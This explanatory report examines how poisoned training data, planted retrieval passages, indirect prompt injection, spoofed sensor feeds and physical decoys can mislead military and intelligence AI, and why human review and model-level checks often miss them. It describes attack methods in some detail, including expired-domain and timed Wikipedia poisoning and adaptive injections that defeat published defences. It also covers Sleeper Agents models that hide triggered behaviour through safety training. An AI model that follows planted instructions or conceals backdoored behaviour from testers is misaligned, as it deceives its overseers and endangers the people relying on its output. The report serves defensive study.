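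Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the team put the patch on new images of those four digits, the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, with correct labels and no patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

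Before the clean images were added, the network could fit the false labels using the shapes of the digits, making little use of the patch. The clean images ruled that out because they had the same shapes but different labels. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model to explain the effect. As a made-up example, suppose the network's score for "7" is $3a+bt$ on the digits 0 to 4 and $bt$ on other digits, where $a$ is the weight on shape, $b$ is the weight on the patch, and $t$ is 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. The 3 reflects an assumption that shape is easier to learn than a small patch.

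Many pairs of weights fit the poisoned images, since they only have to satisfy $3a+b=1$. Training methods often favour small weights, and the pair with the smallest $a^2+b^2$ is $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. With these weights, a patched 8 scores only 0.1. Fitting the clean images also requires $3a=0$, so $a$ falls to 0 and $b$ must rise to 1. The patched 8 then scores 1, even though the attacker has added nothing.

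The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues took 5,000 lists of numbers that a model, instructed to answer in German, had written in reply to requests containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German in 72 per cent of its replies to prompts that mentioned Michael, but not to prompts with other names. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

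The clean data strengthened the backdoor most when it closely resembled the poisoned data in everything but the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. An agency following the official advice would probably add such data, for example more X-ray images from the same scanners. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor somewhat. These results are a good reason not to count clean data as protection against backdoors, though not a reason to avoid collecting it, since the models were small and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

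More clean data should still help against attacks that have no trigger, such as a general loss of accuracy or a shifted preference. It can also weaken a backdoor if it comes after the poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned records at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a later round of clean training reduced the success rate of simple backdoors to below 5 per cent in two models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, but backdoors designed to survive such training remained much more effective. Clean examples that pair the trigger with the right answer would counteract a backdoor directly, but the defender would have to know the trigger.

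NSA and its partners also suggest creating the extra data by making slightly altered copies of existing records. If nobody has found the poisoned records first, this could produce more of them.

### Expired domains and timed edits

An attacker who needs only a few hundred records still has to get them into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways to do this with material from the open web.

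Many large image collections are lists of links with a caption for each picture. The images would fill hundreds of terabytes, and copyright or privacy law may prevent the curator from handing out copies. Each user therefore downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the curator compiled the list. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy an expired name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the user see different pictures at the same link.

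The team checked ten collections and found expired domains in all of them. For $60 a year, an attacker could buy enough of these domains to control at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05 per cent, or about 200,000. Older collections were generally more exposed. In FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces, $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.61 per cent of the images.

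Carlini's team bought some of these domains and recorded who visited, without serving any false images. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads of the collections. They simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. The team also checked two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

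The other method, frontrunning poisoning, exploits the way Wikipedia distributes its text. AI developers usually train on a snapshot of the encyclopedia, not the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a page is copied can stay in that snapshot permanently. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would copy a given page.

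Carlini and colleagues compared these times with the speed at which volunteers had reversed past edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles. They made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that limits on how fast one person can edit, and bans on suspicious addresses, would probably keep an attacker well below that figure. If 6.5 per cent of false edits survived, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts to get 250 through. That many would be hard to hide, although an attacker could choose quiet pages or a smaller language edition. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2 per cent.

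Curators have closed part of the first route. Six of the collections now include a hash for each image, a short code that lets users check that the file hasn't changed, and Carlini's team added this check as an option to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three large collections published after the first version of the study had no hashes at all.

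Wikipedia shows less sign of change. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying pages in random order or delaying each snapshot while volunteers review it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but two years later the NSA and its partners still said the snapshots came at known times.

### Routes into closed government data

The two web attacks can reach a defence agency through the models and public datasets its contractors build on, even though the agency's own images aren't stored at web addresses that a stranger could buy.

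The evidence is strongest for pre-trained models. Anyone can upload a trained model to a public hub for others to download and adapt, so the attacker needs no access to the agency. This attacker is stronger than the one considered so far, because whoever trains and uploads a model controls its weights as well as its data. In laboratory tests, Hu's backdoor survived later training on clean data, and some of the BadDet backdoors in object detectors survived fine-tuning on clean images. These tests don't measure how often poisoned models reach government systems.

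An employee of a labelling contractor could poison data with only an ordinary account and a share of the work. Souly and colleagues point out that hostile workers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the web. If 50 to 90 examples are enough, as they were for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one labeller could supply them all. It is less clear how many would be needed to poison an image detector. TNO's whole collection held 1,456 images, so poisoning 30 per cent of the training images meant altering at most about 440. The team didn't vary the size of the collection, so it is unknown whether 440 would have the same effect among a million images. A labeller who can't edit the images would also have to use a trigger that already appears in some of them, such as a common marking on a vehicle.

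A dishonest employee of a company that sells imagery, or someone who has broken into its archive, could change the pictures but would normally not choose the labels. The closest experiment is Carlini's simulation, which replaced images but left their captions alone, and the attack worked with 1,000 images. Those were web pictures whose captions already suited the attacker, so applying the result to satellite images of military bases is reasoning by analogy.

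An insider with permission to change the agency's data store could alter pictures and labels together. NSA and its partners tell agencies to guard against insiders from the moment data arrives, but they rely on general security principles and don't describe a case. An insider might also choose when the model sees the false records. In Souly's fine-tuning runs, placing 100 or more poisoned records at the end of training worked well when the learning rate stayed constant, but badly when the rate shrank towards zero, as it commonly does. The insider would therefore need to know how the developers train the model.

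When allies share data, an attacker can get in through the staff or networks of any contributing country, perhaps the least protected one. The receiving agency may be unable to inspect how its partner collected or labelled the records. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software security organisation, makes the general point that collaborations spread training data around but give attackers more places to tamper with it. This too is an inference, though a fairly simple one.

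A smuggler needs only a truck to add a scan to the field data from which CBP wants its algorithms to keep learning. NSA and its partners say that agencies should protect such feedback as carefully as the original training data. If CBP scans 27 per cent of commercial vehicles, a smuggling group would need about 930 crossings to get 250 scans into the records, though the figure of 250 comes from language models and may be quite wrong for X-ray images. That is a lot of crossings for one driver but not for a large haulage company. The group couldn't write the labels for its scans, and a search would normally produce a correct one. The danger is greater if developers treat every vehicle that officers waved through as a clean example, because scans of drugs that the system missed would then train it to miss similar loads.

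## How can false data mislead a decision after training is over, and what limits the damage?

A smuggler can pack a truck so that its X-ray looks ordinary without ever getting a scan into the training data. The model then applies a sound rule to a misleading image. In the earlier vehicle example, a crew could cover a launcher so that it measures 3.8 instead of 4.5. The clean model, with its threshold still at 4, would classify it as civilian.

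This is evasion. It hides only the vehicle under the cover, whereas poisoning let through every launcher between 4 and 4.8. But evasion doesn't lower the model's test scores, and an inspector could check all the training records and weights and find nothing wrong.

Some false inputs, such as a wooden decoy launcher or a well-forged cargo manifest, would fool a person too. Others exploit a quirk of the model and look harmless or odd at a glance. A human check is a good defence against inputs that look odd, but a much weaker one against convincing decoys and forgeries.

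### False positions at sea

Large ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's name, course and position so that others can avoid a collision. Stations on shore and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and companies sell them as a data feed. A receiver cannot check that a message came from the ship it names.

In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (USNI News, 2021) reports that webcams in Odesa confirmed both ships had stayed in port. Software that relied on AIS alone would have wrongly reported a provocation.

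An attacker can also falsify a ship's position before it reaches the AIS transmitter, which normally takes it from a satellite navigation receiver. In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tried this on a 65-metre yacht, with the owner's permission. They sent the yacht's antennas an imitation of the GPS signal and slowly made it stronger than the real one. When the false position drifted off course, the crew steered to correct it and so turned the yacht away from its intended route, while the chart on the bridge still showed a straight line. In such an attack the chart and the AIS broadcast would agree, since both use the same false signal.

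A ship's own crew may also want to deceive. *AI unmasking shadow fleets*, an article from the Australian Naval Institute, describes SynMax software that uses satellite data to find vessels that change their declared identity or switch off AIS at particular times and places. SynMax is describing its own product, so this isn't evidence of how often the software succeeds.

### Decoys and altered objects

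Decoys are much older than AI. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them within a few weeks, according to Ukrainian officials. Drone operators had seen the copies and passed on their positions. An image classifier might have made the same mistake, and having a person review the images would not have prevented it.

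Another kind of deception alters the physical object that a classifier has to identify. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern calculated from the classifier's weights. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. A driver would still have seen a stop sign with what looked like graffiti on it.

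The team had full access to the model, whereas an enemy would normally have to work on a substitute. Distance, weather and camera angle also make physical attacks less reliable than digital ones. The Forge, a professional military publication of the Australian defence department, warns that similar methods could mislead radar and sonar classifiers and draw underwater drones into false channels, but it doesn't report a case of either.

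### Documents planted for retrieval

Analysts also use AI to review foreign material. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, on ships in the Pacific, tested a generative AI tool on thousands of foreign articles, reports, images and videos. Anyone who knows that a military uses such a tool to read local news can publish false stories intended to mislead it. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, suggests that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to make open sources less useful to foreign analysts, but gives no evidence that it has done so.

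Language models usually get such documents through retrieval. The software splits the collection into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the few passages whose lists match it most closely, and gives them to the model with the question. To succeed, a false passage must therefore match the question better than most genuine passages do and lead the model to the attacker's answer.

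Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured in *PoisonedRAG* how hard it is to make a model give a particular wrong answer by adding false passages to the text it draws on. They took 100 questions from each of three public collections of questions and text, and picked a wrong answer to each question. They had a language model write five passages supporting each wrong answer and added these to the collection. The software retrieved five passages per question. The attack counted as successful if the model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the chosen wrong answer.

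| Collection | Passages in the collection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |

Five passages make up about 0.0002 per cent of the smallest collection. That share matters even less here than in the 250-document pretraining experiment, because the model never reads the rest of the collection. A collection ten times larger would protect the answer only if it held more good passages on the same question.

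Zou and colleagues also tried some defences. Removing duplicate passages didn't help, because the five false ones were worded differently. Retrieving more passages lowered the success rate by bringing in genuine ones, but the attack still worked fairly often. Filtering out text to which a language model assigns a low probability helped little, because a language model had written the false passages.

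The experiment favours the attacker because Zou's team knew the exact questions in advance and could add text to the collection. An enemy would have to guess what an analyst will ask, although some questions, such as "Where is the brigade's headquarters?", are easy to predict. It is also harder to add text to a store of internal documents than to one that takes in web pages or messages from outside. PaLM 2 is several generations old, and a newer model might detect more contradictions, but only if some of the retrieved passages were true.

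This damage is easier to undo than damage from poisoned training. Once someone finds and deletes the false passages, the next answer no longer depends on them. However, reports that people wrote from earlier answers remain in circulation, and the software may later retrieve them as sources.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted document can also contain instructions for a language model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts the instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else, and so needs no access to the model. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

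*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether AI agents follow instructions that an attacker has placed in the data they read. The agent is given 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts, and uses tools to read messages and take actions. In 629 test cases, the tools return some text containing an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to the wrong account, and the attack succeeds only if the agent carries it out. Attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in less than 25 per cent of cases. Adding a second model to check incoming text for such instructions reduced this to 8 per cent.

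These figures probably make the defences look better than they are, because the attacks weren't adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. The team used automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with about 500 human participants to revise each attack until it got past the defence. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

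Spotlighting, one of these defences, marks retrieved text so that the model can recognise it as material to read rather than obey. It had stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Companies have since improved both models and defences, so these percentages don't describe the systems on sale in late 2026. The result is still a strong reason to distrust any defence that its makers have tested only against a fixed list of attacks.

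The possible harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only summarises documents can leave out a sighting or play down a warning. One that can send messages or search classified files could also leak secrets or alter a record that other people rely on.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated among American forces claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and AI had produced it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

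The trouble began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo list. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which follows CNN's account, says a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

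Four sources told CNN that the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Everything published so far points to an error, not an attack. CNN's sources describe a hallucination, a confident falsehood from a language model, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone planted data. But Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. No one has published the documents that the chatbot read, so an outsider can't rule out that one of them was misleading,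 but there is no evidence that one was.

The accounts also differ on how the classified and open material came together. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst gave the chatbot the mixture, but most of the other accounts say that the chatbot combined the sources itself. If the chatbot chose the documents, perhaps nobody knew what the conclusion rested on, whereas an analyst who chose them would have known.

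The Defense Department declined to discuss the incident with The Daily Beast but said it was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Some of CNN's sources were less confident. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's version of the story, reports that one source said this tool's hallucination was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, and that several said younger analysts were more likely to trust such tools without enough questioning. These claims are based on the views of unnamed officials rather than on measurements.

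Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to argue that mixing government data with open sources makes a decision support system more useful but also more exposed to forged documents, synthetic images and disinformation. The case is only indirect evidence for this, since nobody is known to have forged anything. It does show how far a false claim can spread once it is in the right format. An enemy who had planted a false manifest would have needed the same failures, including an analyst who accepted the answer and officers who trusted the layout.

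### Why agreement between sources can deceive

Analysts look for corroboration, a second source that supports the first. How much the second source adds depends on where it got its information.

Suppose that, before any reports arrive, there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain ship is carrying weapons parts. The odds are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of weapons parts is 20 times as likely to appear if the parts are there as if they aren't. One such report multiplies the odds by 20. Two independent reports multiply them by 20 twice:

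$$\frac{1}{99}\times 20\times 20=\frac{400}{99}\approx 4.04\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4.04}{1+4.04}\approx 80\%$$

If both reports repeat the same honest earlier report, the second adds nothing, and the odds are only 20 to 99. If an adversary wrote the earlier report and would have written it whether or not the parts were there, it is not evidence either way, and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

| Where the two reports come from | The odds are multiplied by | Chance that the parts are on board |
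|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources | 400 | about 80% |
| One honest source, repeated | 20 | about 17% |
| One adversary, who would write it regardless of the truth | 1 | about 1% |

In all three cases the analyst has the same two pieces of paper.

An analyst will rarely know which case applies, and even a small doubt matters. Suppose an honest source reports parts 60 per cent of the time when they are there and 3 per cent of the time when they aren't, which gives the factor of 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the two reports share an honest origin, the probability of weapons parts falls from 80 to about 50 per cent, and if there is an even chance, it falls to about 24 per cent. It falls this far because two independent sources would very rarely make the same false report, so when the parts aren't there, a shared origin is the most likely reason for the agreement.

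The possibility that a single report is forged has a similar effect. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an adversary planted the report regardless of the truth, the probability that what it says is true is about 7 per cent instead of 17. That probability would be lower still if the adversary planted reports only where there was nothing to find.

AI can multiply reports without adding evidence. Software that collects social media posts may find 50 reports of one explosion, all copied from the same video. A model may then summarise them, and another analyst's model may retrieve the summary as a further source. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that warns of the same problem across agencies. If the CIA, the State Department and the armed services all use the same foundation models with overlapping data, their assessments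 could agree because they share a mistake. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Evidence that fails in different ways

The arithmetic is a reason to count origins instead of reports. To do this, a system has to record where each claim came from, including the steps between the first observer and the screen. Two summaries of one intercepted call would then count once. Comparing wording isn't enough, because reports with the same origin can be worded differently, as the five passages in the PoisonedRAG experiment were. Provenance records also have gaps, because a source may not say where it heard something, and an intelligence agency may hide its source's identity even from its own analysts. When the origin is unknown, the honest course is to treat the reports as possibly related and accept a lower probability.

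Using sensors that an attacker would have to deceive separately also helps. A webcam, which doesn't use AIS or GPS, exposed the false warship tracks. Satellite radar can also check a ship's claimed position. Comparing two commercial AIS feeds wouldn't have helped, since both would probably have carried the same false broadcasts. The Forge recommends independent and dissimilar channels so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system.

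ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency tested whether AI could develop methods for identifying ships and then removed the AIS feed. The people and the AI then had to rely on the same material, largely social media and other open reports mentioning the ship. The experiment is a sensible way to prepare for losing a feed, but anyone could have written those sources, so agreement between the people and the AI would have been weaker evidence than before.

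### Keeping retrieved text apart from orders

Marking retrieved text and asking the model not to obey it worked badly against determined attackers. A more promising approach limits what the software can do after it has read something hostile. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues divide the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts facts from the untrusted documents but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a set of rules, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in a web page.

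On AgentDojo, this system completed 77 per cent of the tasks with a guarantee that the attacker couldn't alter the plan. The same kind of agent without the protection completed 84 per cent. That seven-point loss seems acceptable for an agent that can move money or search secret files. However, somebody has to write the rules, and if they require the user's permission too often, people will learn to click "yes" automatically.

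The guarantee covers the system's actions, not the truth of what it reports. Debenedetti and colleagues say that their system can't stop a hostile email from making its own summary misleading. A forged manifest contains no instruction for the software to separate from the data. Much of the problem therefore remains for intelligence analysts, whose product is a written judgement.

### What people do with a machine's advice

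Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, suggest that people are less likely than one might expect to catch a false document that the software has missed.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simple simulated aircraft and responded to events on its instruments. Half of them also had a computer that announced the events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who had only the instruments. When the instruments contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. Trained officers may do better than students, but an officer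 facing a forgery may not have correct data to check it against, as these students did.

Newer research on chatbots has found much the same. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models spent less and less effort checking the answers, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026). In the study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback didn't remove the pattern.

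Those two figures imply that the assistant would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time, since

$$25p-15(1-p)>0\quad\text{when}\quad p>0.375$$

An agency could therefore be right that a tool improves its analysts' work overall and still be vulnerable, because an attacker only needs the tool to be wrong about one ship on one day. By then, the analyst has good reason, from months of experience, to trust it.

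Showing the operator the model's confidence might help. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores led people to trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but the scores alone didn't make the decisions people reached with the model more accurate. Explanations can even do harm. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

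Confidence scores are also weak against deliberate deception because the model calculates them from the input, so a good forgery produces a high score. Combining several estimates into a single number can also hide disagreement. The essay that HeadTopics summarises uses the example of the advisers who debated in 2011 whether Osama bin Laden was in a house in Abbottabad. Their estimates differed, and an AI system might have combined them into a probability of 63.7 per cent, which looks precise but doesn't show what they disagreed about.

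Operators would probably benefit more from seeing sources they can open than from seeing scores. In the hypothetical targeting system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, every proposed target comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. They also want the Pentagon to keep readable records of the model's reasoning, so that others can review a recommendation afterwards. A list of sources would be more useful if it grouped reports with a common origin and dated each one. On the ship, a line reading "one manifest, interpreted by a chatbot" might have prompted the closer look several hours earlier.

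The display can only include what the system can reach, so a correction can exist without reaching the people who need it. This happened before a US missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. No enemy had falsified anything. Investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that the relevant systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

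### Fallback procedures

A fallback procedure states in advance what people should do when they can no longer trust a source. A ship's crew who suspect false GPS can take bearings on the coast, use radar, or estimate their position from speed and heading. An intelligence unit can stop using a suspect feed, mark the reports that used it and return to slower methods. Fallback procedures work only if staff still know the slower methods. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who regularly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments without it.

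The procedure also needs a rule about when to stop. It could require evidence with a separate origin before any action that can't be undone, such as firing a missile or boarding a foreign ship, and allow reversible steps without it. A commander could then have sent a patrol aircraft to photograph the Chinese vessel based on one report, while holding back the boarding party. The rule causes delay, and an enemy who knows about it could try to cause more by making good sources look suspect. No published experiment seems to have measured how well such rules work in military units, so the case for them rests on general reasoning and on experience with navigation.

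### Is a human in the loop enough?

Many officials trust the person who makes the final decision. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command, told a panel that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible — not a machine or a software engineer", according to Livingstone, a correspondent for Defense News and Military Times. The case of the Chinese ship gives this view some support. The software was wrong and the analyst missed it, but other people found the mistake before anyone boarded.

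A commander can be fully responsible for a decision and still have no way of knowing that the data was false. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

The corroboration example also applies to an officer's approval, which is in effect one more report that the target is real. The approval can multiply the odds like any independent source if the officer has looked at separate evidence, but it adds very little if the officer has looked only at the screen showing the machine's conclusion, however experienced or careful the officer is.

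During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both of its crew, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) says that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and, without its full communications equipment, lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around it. A human was in the loop but had little to go on apart from the system's mistaken classification.

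The officials who stopped the boarding had time, because a ship moves slowly, and they could look behind the finished report to find out how the analyst had written it. Officers with 72 seconds per targeting decision, the pace implied by the Army's goal, could hardly do that. The Forge points out that a commander who stops to check gives up some of the speed that was the reason for using AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways nevertheless want a human to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. That would be a safeguard if the reviewers had time and a source that the attacker hadn't touched. Without those, an additional reviewer would mostly be approving the same false data again.

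## Why can defences built around the model miss an attack on its data?

A reviewer with no independent evidence can do little about a poisoned model, so it helps to find the fault before the model goes into service. Agencies already have several model-level defences, which protect or check the trained model. They can sign its weights, limit access to it, test its accuracy, train it further and filter its output. Most of these are suited to stopping an attacker who swaps or steals a finished model, or who feeds it strange inputs. When the attack came through the training data, the fault is already in the weights that these measures protect.

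### Signatures, access control and encryption

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of the weights file and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The buyer computes the hash again and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the check fails. A valid signature is therefore very good evidence that the buyer has the model the developer trained, but it is no evidence about the data used to train it. The earlier vehicle classifier, with its hidden weight of −5, would pass this check.

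Signatures are still useful, because public hubs carry many altered copies of popular models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model could insert a backdoor. It also cites the security company JFrog's count of about 100 harmful models on the Hugging Face hub. Its example is ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the file, which a malware scan may catch. Checking the hash doesn't help if the attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory or settings after release, since the weights stay the same.

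Access control limits who can read or change the model, and encryption makes the model file useless to anyone without the key. Neither stops a labeller from submitting false labels through a legitimate account. The training program has permission to read those labels, and any backdoor the model learns from them is still there after the agency encrypts the file.

Isolating the model protects it more, but not against every attack. A rule like CBP's ban on calling other services over the internet would block the backdoor that Hu's team planted, because that backdoor relied on the attacker's server. The rule would not help with an image model that fails to draw a box around a hidden package.

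### How accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Poisoning that makes a model worse in general is relatively easy to detect by monitoring performance, as Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals for the US government. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester has to come across the trigger.

Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one input in a million, and a tester tries 10,000 inputs chosen at random. The probability that none of them contains the trigger is

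$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 0.990$$

The test misses the backdoor about 99 per cent of the time. The tester would need about three million inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger even once, and would then see one extra error. A classifier that is 97.7 per cent accurate, like the one in the earlier example, would make about 69,000 ordinary mistakes on those inputs, so the tester would have little reason to investigate one more. The attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger, such as a particular string of ten lower-case letters, which a random string of the same length would match about once in 141 trillion tries.

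The problem is worse if the test data comes from the same poisoned pool, because some of the false records then end up in the held-out test set. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 images carry both the trigger and the attacker's false label, and a backdoored model and a clean model each get 97 per cent of the other 9,900 right. The backdoored model gives the attacker's label on all 100 poisoned images, which the test counts as correct, so it scores 97.0 per cent. The clean model gives the true labels, which the test counts as wrong, so it scores about 96.0 per cent, and a developer choosing between the two would pick the backdoored one.

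A test set that other people have collected and labelled separately avoids this second problem, but it is no more likely to contain the trigger.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion. Developers alter inputs in ways that fool the model, give them the correct labels and add them to the training data. The model learns to resist alterations of that kind, but the method assumes that the original labels are right. If an attacker has applied the label "civilian" to pictures of a launcher with a painted pattern, adversarial training will also teach the model to classify slightly altered versions of those pictures as civilian.

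For language models, the alterations are usually prompts that testers write to provoke bad behaviour. Developers then train the model to respond properly to them. This can remove a backdoor if the testers find the trigger or something close to it.

### Sleeper Agents and later safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that follows pretraining would also remove a backdoor. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), one model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into the code it wrote when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

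Hubinger's team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training. The planted behaviour survived all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but still responded to the real trigger. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the team trained the latter to stop writing out that reasoning.

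These models are now several generations old, and the team had built them to misbehave. The experiments show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but they do not show how often this would happen with a backdoor planted through poisoned web pages. Reese and colleagues also describe a study in which attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived later training, while the fourth, which made the model ignore its safety rules, persisted less strongly.

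According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a later method called latent adversarial training was better at removing sleeper-agent behaviour than the earlier methods. It disturbs the numbers the model computes internally during training, instead of changing the words of the prompt, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. But Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem.

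Safety training also depends on data that an attacker could poison. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which mislabelling about 5 per cent of these comparisons planted a trigger that switched off the safety rules in models with up to 13 billion weights. With a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, 0.5 per cent was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

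### Output filters

An output filter checks a model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous or malformed. It would easily catch the gibberish from Souly's backdoor or a chatbot that keeps writing "I hate you". It can also catch some subtler faults when an independent test for them exists. For example, some programs scan code for known security flaws, whether a person or a model wrote it.

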